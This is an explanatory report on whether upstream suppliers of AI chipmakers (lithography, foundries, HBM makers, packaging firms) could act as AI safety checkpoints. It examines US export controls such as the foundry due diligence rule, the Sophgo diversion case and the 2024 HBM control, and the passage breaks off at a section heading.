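# Could component suppliers upstream of chipmakers serve as AI safety checkpoints?

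## Who supplies AI chipmakers, and what a checkpoint would have to do

An AI processor is a chip that performs the arithmetic behind large AI models, usually in a data centre with thousands of others. Chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design these chips and sell them under their own names, but few of them manufacture much themselves. They rely on upstream suppliers that print circuits on silicon, produce the memory, join the parts into one working unit, or build the machines for all of that work. Two or three companies hold nearly the whole market at several of these steps, and one step has only a single supplier.

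Governments already exploit this concentration. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that officials can govern computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can withhold physical chips, chips can be counted, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making them. A supplier could in principle help by vetting its customers, turning some of them away, or telling a regulator what it sold. How much that would achieve depends on what the supplier knows about where its product ends up.

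### From the lithography machine to the AI model

Chip production depends on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most of the layers of every chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the Dutch company as the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines and lists Canon and Nikon of Japan as its main competitors in DUV. ASML's share of all lithography is about 83%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It sold only 327 lithography systems in 2025, 48 of them EUV, and two customers accounted for 38% of its sales. ASML depends on one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, for all its lenses and mirrors. Other steps, such as depositing and etching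 material, need machines from other companies. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA after ASML in a market worth $136 billion.

The buyers of these machines include foundries, which fabricate chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC of China, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share at 72.5% for the previous quarter, within a point of Counterpoint's figure for the same months. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected a 44% share for 2026 under a wider definition of the industry that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. All of these figures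 include chips for phones and cars, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processor manufacturing, since Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which develops custom AI chips for other companies, all buy their advanced wafers from TSMC.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, and three companies produce 97% of it by wafer output, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK hynix of South Korea took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. The three leading suppliers stay the same, but their ranking changes quickly. Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, and the investment bank Bernstein estimated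 that it overtook SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Checkpoint duties imposed only on the market leader would have missed a growing share of HBM sales within a year.

Memory makers produce HBM separately from the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two by placing the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base. TSMC also does most of this work. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed estimates that put TSMC's 2026 capacity for its main packaging method, CoWoS, at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at partner companies. That gives TSMC about 70% of the total. Nvidia alone had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. The partners are contractors that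 assemble and test chips, which US rules call OSATs. In 2024, ASE of Taiwan had 44.6% of the ten largest OSATs' revenue, Amkor of the United States had 15.2%, and the Chinese companies JCET and Tongfu had 12% and 8% (Lapedus, *ASE, Amkor Top OSAT Rankings But China Gains Ground*). These shares cover packaging of every kind, most of it far simpler than the work on AI processors.

The chipmaker sells the processor to a server builder such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell or Supermicro, which installs it in a rack with networking and cooling. The rack goes to a data-centre owner, often a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The cloud provider then rents computing time to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or uses it for its own models. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, finds only a few suppliers at many levels of this chain and a growing number of companies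 that operate at several levels. Google, for example, designs processors, owns data centres and trains models, and Samsung makes memory and runs a foundry.

China is building a second supply chain alongside this one. Huawei designs the processors, and SMIC has made 7-nanometre-generation chips for Huawei with DUV machines alone. That method can take 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine, according to Tom's Hardware. In memory, the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of ordinary DRAM revenue from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, but its HBM still trails the three leaders'.

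### What each company can see

The table lists what a company at each step of the path would normally learn from doing its job, without asking its customer extra questions.

| Step | What the company sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography maker | The plant that buys the machine, its address, and the machine's condition at each service visit | Whose chips the machine prints |
| Foundry | The designer's name, the full circuit layout, the number of wafers, the packaging site | Who will own the finished processors |
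| Memory maker | The buyer, the type and number of stacks, the plant that receives them | Whether every stack goes into the processor the buyer described |
| Packaging company | Processor and memory together, and the number of units that work | Who will own the servers |
| Chipmaker | Direct buyers and quantities, and often the data centre behind a large order | Resale by distributors, and who rents the processors |
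| Server builder | The make-up of each server and its delivery address | Later moves, and who rents the servers |
| Data-centre owner | Where each processor is, which customer uses it, for how long | In most cases, the model a customer is training |
| AI developer | The model itself | Usually, how its processors reached the data centre |

Companies near the top of this list know the most about quantities, but only those near the bottom know how the chips are used. A memory maker has few customers and knows them well. Hsiao (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted…* that SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. But a memory maker delivers its stacks to a packaging plant, and the data centre where they will run may be two or three sales away.

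South Korean customs data show HBM exports by region of origin and destination country, in enough detail for Bernstein to estimate each company's HBM revenue. Kwon reported that 22% of the HBM exported in September 2026 went to Malaysia. Malaysia is a centre of chip assembly, so this figure also gives little idea of who will end up using the memory.

Lithography is the extreme case. According to Intel, one of ASML's newest EUV machines weighs 150 tonnes, ships in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, so ASML can hardly fail to know where it is. But the machine may print phone chips one month and AI processors the next, for designers that have no contract with ASML. It will also stay in use for a long time, since about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, some of them with second owners.

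A foundry is well placed to recognise an AI processor because it receives the layout of every layer of the chip, but it cannot tell from the layout whether the designer is acting for somebody else. A packaging company knows less about the design, but it handles the physical parts and is the only contractor that can count both processors and memory stacks in one place.

### The four duties of a checkpoint

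Here, a checkpoint is a supplier with at least one of four duties: to vet customers, refuse some of them, report sales, or account for quantities. To see how these duties differ, suppose that Alder, a young chipmaker, orders 80,000 stacks of HBM from a Korean memory maker, with 64,000 to be delivered to a packaging company in Malaysia and 16,000 to a trading company in another country.

Before the sale, the memory maker finds out who owns and finances Alder, whether Alder has a processor that uses this type of memory, and whether a foundry is making that processor. It asks the same about the two recipients. Most of the answers are not in its own records, so the quality of the vetting depends on how hard it presses for them and whether the foundry will confirm what Alder says.

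Suppose the trading company has no packaging line and cannot explain why it wants bare memory. The memory maker then refuses that part of the order and ships the remaining 64,000 stacks. In a shortage, the refusal costs the memory maker little because other customers are waiting for the same stacks. In a glut, it would lose the revenue and be more tempted to accept a weak explanation.

Reporting means telling a public authority who bought what, how much, when, and where it will be delivered. The memory maker should report refusals as well as sales. Otherwise Alder can take the same request for 16,000 stacks to either of the other two large makers, which have no reason to know that a competitor turned it down.

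The last task is accounting for quantities, which means checking that the numbers add up. If each Alder processor takes eight stacks, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, the 64,000 stacks are enough for 8,000 processors. The packaging company says it has assembled 7,000, of which 4,900 work and 2,100 failed testing. Those 7,000 used 56,000 stacks, so 8,000 stacks should still be in its storeroom. If an inspector finds none there, memory for 1,000 processors has gone somewhere else.

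This calculation is weakest on scrap, because it relies on the plant's declared success rate. That rate is 70%, the same as AI Frontiers assumed when it estimated Chinese output. If the plant had declared 60% while achieving 70%, 700 working processors would have gone unrecorded, even though every stack would have appeared to be accounted for. Checking the accounts therefore requires inspecting the failed units, or at least comparing the plant with others doing similar work.

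The research group Epoch AI already does something similar for the whole industry. It estimates how many processors of each type the chipmakers produced, works out how much wafer, packaging and memory capacity each one needed, and compares the totals with world supply. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI put the supply behind 2025's chips at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. A wafer carries a dozen or more large AI processors, so the uncertainty in that range amounts to more than half a million processors. Such estimates can track the industry's growth but are too imprecise to reveal Alder's missing thousand, which the suppliers' own delivery records could show.

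### How export control works

Suppliers already have some of these duties under export-control law, which covers dual-use items, meaning products with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers this law. BIS can grant or deny a licence, which is official permission to make a particular export, or attach conditions to it. Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one is needed depends on what the item is, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

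For item-based export controls, BIS lists products by technical characteristics, such as the precision of a lithography machine. Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on the destination country. Other governments keep similar lists. ASML needs licences to export its EUV machines and certain DUV immersion machines under Dutch, US and other laws.

End-user controls restrict exports to named buyers. The main American one is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, organisations and individuals that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a special licence to supply them, and BIS rarely grants one. Allies' powers to do this vary, and AI Frontiers points out that Japanese law offers much less scope for restricting exports to specific companies. This matters because Japan's Tokyo Electron is one of the largest equipment makers.

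End-use controls can cover products that are on no control list. An ordinary pump or chip needs a licence if the exporter knows it will serve a prohibited purpose, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Since 2022 the United States has applied the same approach to plants in China that make advanced chips.

Much then depends on the meaning of "knows". American regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and they allow officials to infer it when an exporter has deliberately avoided the facts. A sales manager who suspects the truth and avoids asking therefore has knowledge in the legal sense. BIS also lists examples of red flags, which are warning signs that an exporter must investigate before shipping. A buyer may be reluctant to say what the product is for, order equipment that does not fit its line of business, decline the usual installation and training, or give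 a freight forwarder as the final destination. Alder's trading company would have raised at least one red flag. An exporter who cannot clear up a red flag should hold the shipment or apply for a licence.

The knowledge standard demands much of an honest exporter but little of a careless one whose paperwork looks plausible. Diversion means passing goods to a buyer or use that the licence or the rules forbid. The standard is also poorly suited to diversion that happens three sales later, because the exporter may have asked every question it could and received false answers.

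US export controls can bind a Korean memory maker or a Taiwanese foundry because the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology or tools, on which almost every advanced chip plant depends. A version from December 2024 also covers chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with US technology, but it exempts companies based in countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Foreign suppliers covered by the rule must answer to their own governments as well.

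Of the four duties, these laws mostly impose vetting and refusing, one shipment at a time. A 2025 US rule adds reporting requirements for foundries and packaging companies that make advanced chips. Exporters generally do not have to reconcile their deliveries over a year.

### Keeping chips from rivals, and making AI safe

Nearly all the chip rules aim to keep processors, and the means of making them, away from particular countries and companies. The American controls on HBM, for example, were meant to slow China's production of AI chips. Making AI development safe wherever it happens is a separate aim. Sastry and colleagues think it would involve tracking who is building advanced AI and enforcing rules against reckless or malicious development. They treat the existing export controls as only an early and partial use of computing power to govern AI.

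To keep chips from a rival, a supplier needs to know the buyer's identity, owners and location, all of which it can look into before shipping. Safety depends on which model the developer trains, how it tests the model and what it does when a test goes badly. Little of that has happened when a memory maker ships its stacks, months before the processor enters service and perhaps years before a given training run. A well-financed American developer with poor safeguards would pass every check that export law requires, while a cautious university laboratory could fail them all because of its address.

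Export law also applies only when something crosses a border or passes to a foreigner. An American chipmaker needs no export licence to sell finished processors to a data centre in Texas, however the owner intends to use them. But the memory in those processors probably came from South Korea and the silicon from Taiwan, so parts cross borders even when the chipmaker and customer are both American. A safety duty on suppliers could therefore cover processors that export control misses at the final sale, though it would need a new legal basis and the support of the South Korean and Taiwanese governments.

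An embargo on China and a safety scheme would share some machinery. Both need to know who holds large numbers of processors, and diversion harms both, because a developer with an untracked stock can ignore a safety rule as easily as an embargo. But the two aims conflict over China's own suppliers. Anyone trying to hold back Chinese AI would treat SMIC and CXMT as targets, while a safety scheme that covered AI development everywhere would need them as checkpoints. A tighter embargo also gives China more reason to build a supply chain without foreign suppliers. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of governing AI through computing power. It has already begun. AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese companies would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100 of 2022, though it warned that the figure was highly uncertain.

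## The rule that makes foundries and packaging companies vet chip designers

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon, cut from a wafer, that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and TSMC said it had supplied nothing to Huawei since. But the die matched one that TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

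A congressional letter put Sophgo's orders at about $500 million. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in 2026 that Huawei had used Sophgo as a front to obtain "millions of controlled Ascend logic dies", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. If both figures are right, TSMC earned at most about $250 per die. The orders equaled about half a percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of $90 billion, so they would hardly have stood out in its accounts. In a letter the committee published in December 2025, Moolenaar argued that Huawei's flagship chip had in effect come from Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea supplied the memory, which BIS had put under separate controls in December 2024.

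### What TSMC could have known

To refuse Sophgo's orders, TSMC would have had to discover either that the chip was too powerful to sell to a Chinese company or that it was really for Huawei.

TSMC could have judged the chip's performance to some extent, because it knew the manufacturing process, the size of the die and the number of wafers Sophgo wanted. But a Chinese designer that wasn't on the Entity List could order chips below the American performance limits without a licence, and TSMC relied largely on the designer to say whether a chip was below them. A foundry receives the full layout, but BIS later acknowledged that contracts can forbid it to analyse a customer's confidential design files, and that it is also difficult to work out a chip's performance from those files.

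The link to Huawei was harder to find because the layout could not show whom Sophgo was acting for. TSMC had an unusual advantage, since it had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before 2020 and could have compared Sophgo's design with it, if its contracts allowed. TechInsights found the link by opening a finished product. A foundry could do the same with processors on the market, but by then its dies would already have shipped.

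### From a red flag to a presumption

BIS had tried to help foundries with this problem in October 2023. It told them to treat an order as a red flag if the product would contain both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon decided that this was too weak, and explained why in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits, and the flag did not help foundries check customers' statements about such chips. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. BIS also reported persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

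The new rule, widely known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It applies to foundries, which BIS calls "front-end fabricators", and to packaging companies, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, BIS presumes that the chip is an AI processor for data centres and falls under the strictest chip controls. The presumption also covers any logic chip whose transistors stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. This includes the main processor of nearly every recent smartphone, so the rule would be unworkable without ways to overcome the presumption.

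BIS chose this trigger because a foundry always knows which process it is using, without having to trust the customer's claims or open the design file. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies and does not cover finished servers, so it mainly affects shipments from a foundry to a designer or a packaging plant.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

A company that cannot overcome the presumption must follow every licensing requirement for advanced AI processors. In January 2025 that meant a licence for any destination, because BIS had just imposed a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The dependence on that regulation later caused problems.

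Under **the designer route**, a foundry can make and ship a chip based on the designer's own statement about its performance if the designer is on a BIS list of 33 approved companies. The list includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras, as well as less obvious names such as Boeing, Nokia and the payments company Block. A committee of several US agencies chose them after considering each company's export-control record, any doubts about its ownership, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Other companies can apply through a procedure that BIS took from its older scheme for pre-approved foreign customers, unless their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

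BIS also created a temporary category of "authorised" designers. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries made up mostly of American allies, have no parent in China or another embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. BIS expected these places to account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without a licence. The status was originally to be open to every qualifying company until 13 April 2026. After that, a designer would have to apply for full approval and would stay authorised for only 180 days after applying.

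**The foundry route** is for designers with neither status. The foundry can overcome the presumption if it packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

**The packaging route** has the same limits, but the attestation comes from one of 24 approved packaging companies, including ASE, Amkor, TSMC, Samsung and Intel. JCET and Tongfu are not on the list because both are Chinese.

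Alder, the invented chipmaker from the previous section, designs a 500-square-millimetre die for a process that can fit 90 million transistors into each square millimetre. BIS does not require anyone to count individual transistors, so the foundry multiplies the density by the area and gets 45 billion. Alder plans to put HBM beside the die.

Under the 2023 guidance, the chip's 45 billion transistors were below the 50 billion threshold and raised no red flag, so the foundry could have accepted Alder's word that the chip was below the performance limits. Under the 2025 rule, the presumption applies as soon as the foundry sees that the process is finer than 16 nanometres. The chip has too many transistors for the foundry or packaging route, and its HBM rules out the higher limits that start in 2027. The foundry can supply Alder only if Alder is an approved or authorised designer, or if the foundry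 complies with the licensing requirements for an AI processor.

This rule would have made it much harder for Sophgo to get its chips made. As a Chinese company, it could not have become an approved or authorised designer. TSMC would have needed a licence for a die above 30 billion transistors, and for a smaller one, TSMC or an approved packaging company would have had to vouch for the finished package. But a similar company registered in an allied country, with its Chinese owner well hidden, could have met the criteria for an authorised designer on paper. Catching it would then have depended on how well the foundry vetted its customers.

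### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

BIS wrote a questionnaire for that purpose, which the foundry must complete for every authorised designer. Its questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it matches an entry on the US government's combined list of restricted parties, and who else is involved in the transaction. They also cover general warning signs, such as a party that seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain away counts as a red flag. BIS warned that the form does not list every check a foundry should make.

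The foundry then reports to BIS every quarter. Each report contains each authorised designer's name, address and contact person, the completed form, and the products and quantities the designer bought that were, or that BIS presumed to be, advanced AI chips. The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered the three months to the end of April. BIS gave the job to foundries because few companies can make such chips, so a handful of foundries can check a much larger number of designers and packaging companies.

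This rule comes closer to a full checkpoint than any other chip rule has. The foundry must vet its customer, refuse to ship if the presumption stands and it has no licence, and report what it sold. But it does not have to reconcile the number of dies it shipped with the number of finished processors that left the packaging plant.

The reports also cover only authorised designers. They leave out designers that rely on the foundry or packaging route, which are neither authorised nor approved, even though BIS knows less about them than about anyone else. They leave out approved designers too. This makes sense for keeping chips from China, since BIS has already vetted Nvidia and considers it unlikely to lie about a chip's performance. But it is a serious limitation for AI safety, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the processors on which companies outside China train large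 models. A regulator would therefore learn little from the reports about how much computing power was coming onto the market. The criteria for approval also don't cover how a designer's customers develop AI.

### Why BIS counts transistors on the finished package

A designer that wants to avoid attention can split a large processor into smaller dies. Suppose Alder orders dies of 25 billion transistors each, well below 30 billion. A packaging contractor then combines two of them with HBM to make a processor with 50 billion transistors. This is an ordinary way to build an AI processor. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, joins two dies in one package.

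A foundry looking at its own wafers would see only dies with 25 billion transistors each. The 2023 red flag would not have covered even the finished product, which has exactly 50 billion, because it applied only above that number. The 2025 rule counts all the dies in the package together, so the total exceeds its 30-billion threshold.

Counting this way means that someone who knows the final package has to vouch for it. That is why a foundry can vouch only if it does the packaging itself, and why an independent packaging company's word counts only if BIS has vetted the company. Otherwise, a designer could take two dies that raise no concern separately and have them combined at a plant that would vouch for any package.

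A designer could sell packages of 29 billion transistors, just under the limit, and wire several thousand of them together in a data centre. BIS considers a package under the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, which is plausible for today's most capable processors. But transistor count is only a stand-in for performance, so the rule needs revising as designs change. BIS planned for some of this by including the higher limits for 2027 and 2029.

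### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, filed detailed comments in March 2025. Its members earn about 70% of their revenue abroad, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but several of its points are hard to dismiss.

The most important objection concerns the packaging route. Before a foundry can send wafers to an approved packaging company on behalf of a designer with neither status, it must have that company's attestation about the finished chip. But the chip isn't finished at that point, so the packaging company can only describe the package it plans to build. Even that requires technical details from the foundry, which can't ship until it has the attestation. The association said an accurate attestation was impossible at this stage and asked BIS to drop the requirement for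 shipments from a foundry to an approved packaging company.

BIS asks for the attestation early because it was worried about diversion between the foundry and the packaging company, and the foundry can do little about bare dies once they have left. The association's proposal would still leave a safeguard, because the packaging company faces the same presumption when it ships the finished chip, and by then it can count what it has built. The disagreement is about how far to trust the packaging company. The early attestation adds little beyond a written commitment if BIS has vetted the company well, and otherwise it is only as reliable as the company is honest.

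Comparing the number of dies shipped with the number of finished chips would make the early attestation more useful. Suppose a foundry ships 10,000 of Alder's 25-billion-transistor dies to a plant that has promised to put one die in each package. If 90% of the packages work, the plant should produce 9,000 finished chips. If it is secretly putting two dies in each package, it will produce closer to 4,500. Anyone who compared the two records would see the problem within weeks, but the rule does not require the foundry or the packaging company to compare them.

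The association also asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since they are far below the limit and unlikely to be used to train AI. To address the concern that someone could combine several of them, it suggested that BIS could restrict the exemption to chips without HBM or a fast connection between dies.

The association also complained about how the rule treats prototypes. Foundries often put designs from several customers on one shared wafer run, called a shuttle, to split the cost, and a customer may get only a few hundred dies. The association proposed exempting up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shuttle. Six hundred dies are no threat by themselves, but a designer could collect 6,000 by joining ten shuttles, so a yearly limit would be safer. The association's request to exempt a foundry's own test chips, which go to a packaging company and come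 straight back, is easier to accept.

Designers fill empty areas of a chip with "dummy" transistors that do no computing but help the manufacturing process run evenly. The association wanted BIS to exclude these from the transistor count. The official count is density times area, so a die with a lot of filler gets the same count as a densely packed one of the same size. The association also pointed out that only the company that assembles a package can check its transistor count. Yet the approved list includes firms whose main business is testing, such as Doosan Tesna and Ardentec.

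The association went further on subsidiaries, asking that every subsidiary of an approved packaging company count as approved and that a parent's attestation be enough for a plant in an embargoed country such as China. It argued that foreign competitors would otherwise take the business. BIS had refused to consider companies with headquarters in those countries because they could be heavily pressured to give foundries false information. A plant in China with an American parent could face similar pressure, so this is the weakest of the association's requests.

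### Was the rule still in force?

In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It made no such announcement about the foundry rule, but the foundry rule had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide licence requirement. Without that requirement, the presumption had much less effect. A foundry might still have to presume that a chip was an advanced AI processor, but if the designer was in, say, Malaysia, the older rules did not require a licence to send an AI processor there.

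The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted as if the rule still applied when it extended one of the rule's deadlines in April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off for authorised designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026, giving designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers. However, the amendment changed only the date and did not settle what a foundry had to do for a customer outside China.

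A congressional letter of 17 July to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, published on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), described a loophole in the foundry rule that "remains open today". Kessler had testified that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be breaking US rules. That is true, because supplying a Chinese-owned company requires a licence wherever the company is, but a foundry that believes a front company's story has no reason to apply for one. The presumption was useful because it forced the foundry to ask for evidence before it knew that anything was wrong.

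Moolenaar wrote to Kessler in August, asking BIS to clarify that the foundry rule remained in effect. According to the reporter Alexandra Alper, he argued that the rule existed to close the loophole that Huawei and Sophgo had used. He pointed out that foundries could not tell whether they could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the rule's checks. Tom's Hardware also misreported the rule's status, writing that the administration had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the foundry rule, when the announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule.

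This kind of doubt may damage a checkpoint nearly as much as repeal would. A foundry that keeps vetting strictly may lose business to one that reads the law more leniently, and neither can be sure which reading is right.

### Which designers lost which routes in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule, in force from 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and narrows the ways to overcome the foundry presumption. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips, so the controls still cover chips from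 foundries in Taiwan and South Korea.

Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Exports to countries including China, Russia and several Gulf states already needed licences.

Designers in any of these places lose the foundry and packaging routes, as 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Designers elsewhere lose them too if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Russia or another of the countries that already needed licences, but the designer route remains open.

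| Designer | Designer route | Foundry and packaging routes |
|---|---|---|
| One of the approved designers, such as Nvidia | Open | Not needed |
| A small South Korean or German company with no Chinese parent | Open to all who qualify until 31 December 2026, then for 180 days after applying, or permanently with approval | Open |
| A Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Only with BIS approval | Closed since November 2026 |
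| A company anywhere with a Chinese parent | Closed | Closed since November 2026 |

The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from getting AI chips made without a licence. According to 이, they could set up a company in South-East Asia, keep each chip's transistor count below the limit, and have a South Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips. The supplier's attestation could be accurate even if the buyer was a front for someone else. BIS therefore no longer lets a foundry or packaging company clear a Malaysian designer by itself. Either the designer must get approval from the US government or the supplier must apply for a licence.

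This suggests that BIS trusts suppliers to measure chips more than it trusts them to judge customers. That fits the Sophgo case, where the missing fact was who the real customer was. Under the new rule, BIS still expects foreign foundries to check their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

Elsewhere the presumption has less effect than it did in January 2025. The worldwide licence requirement is gone, so a chip that BIS presumes to be an AI processor can go to a designer in South Korea or Germany without a licence, provided that no Chinese owner is involved. The designer's status matters most when the dies have to pass through a country on the licence list, which now includes Malaysia, a major packaging centre. A shell company in Seoul or Munich therefore faces lighter checks than an honest start-up in Kuala Lumpur, and an evader with enough money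 could avoid the stricter checks by moving.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean: Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They keep their approved status, but their attestations no longer help customers in the countries that lost the packaging route. 이 reported that small designers without approval had been the main users of the two closed routes, and feared that the change would harm Samsung's foundry and the packaging companies. There is no figure yet for lost orders. Samsung's foundry business is far smaller than TSMC's, so losing small customers may hurt it more.

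The original list of 33 approved designers included no South Korean companies, not even Samsung, which designs chips as well as making them. South Korean designers have relied on authorised status, which from 2027 will last only 180 days from the date of an application. A young South Korean chipmaker with a 45-billion-transistor processor will need approval to be sure of using a packaging plant in Malaysia. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and has already moved the deadline once, so the date may change again.

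Taiwan, home of TSMC, plans to align its own law with the American rule. In a related step in June 2025, its trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to a list of companies that Taiwanese exporters may not supply without a licence. At present, TSMC's duty to presume that a chip is an AI processor comes from Washington, and the doubts of 2025 and 2026 showed how easily a change of policy there can weaken it. A Taiwanese law would keep the duty in force after such a change and let Taiwanese officials enforce it where TSMC keeps its order books and makes most of its wafers.

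Taiwan has commercial reasons to act, too. In its November rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export-control system. An aligned law would help protect TSMC's customers from all three. Taiwan would also have to keep up with American amendments, and BIS has changed the foundry rule twice in 2026.

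## High-bandwidth memory: the 2024 export rule and the smuggling around it

The foundry rule covers the processor die, which is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For two years after the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, Chinese companies could still buy HBM in bulk. The 2022 and 2023 rules put no country-wide limit on it, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei got most of its HBM from Samsung.

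On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). Chinese AI processors relied on imported HBM, so BIS expected the control to slow their production even when a Chinese foundry had made the dies.

### What the rule controls

BIS needed a definition that would cover HBM but not the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. It chose memory bandwidth density, which is the amount of data a stack can move each second divided by the area it covers. The control applies to anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

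BIS said it limited density, meaning speed per unit of area, because companies could have got around a limit on speed alone by using smaller stacks. Suppose a stack covers 100 square millimetres and delivers 400 gigabytes per second, a density of 4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Under a speed limit of 300 gigabytes per second, a memory maker could have replaced that stack with two half-size ones delivering 200 each, and a chipmaker could have put both in its processor. Each small stack would pass the speed limit, but its density would still be 4.

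BIS noted that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold of 2, since HBM is designed to move data quickly out of a small area. The definition doesn't depend on industry standards, so a memory maker can't escape it by designing a non-standard product. But if a stack comes in its own package, the exporter divides its bandwidth by the area of the package, so the same 400 gigabytes per second in a package of 250 square millimetres would score only 1.6. That is below the threshold, though BIS would probably regard such a package as evasion.

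A much larger gap concerns HBM already joined to a processor. If processing is the package's "dominant function", exporters ignore the memory and classify the whole package by its processing power. HBM attached to a die that only controls the memory stays under the HBM rule. BIS reasoned that it was worried about HBM sold on its own, and that existing controls on finished processors were sufficient for the rest. That reasoning holds only if nobody buys a finished package to remove the memory.

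### How the rule reaches Samsung and SK hynix

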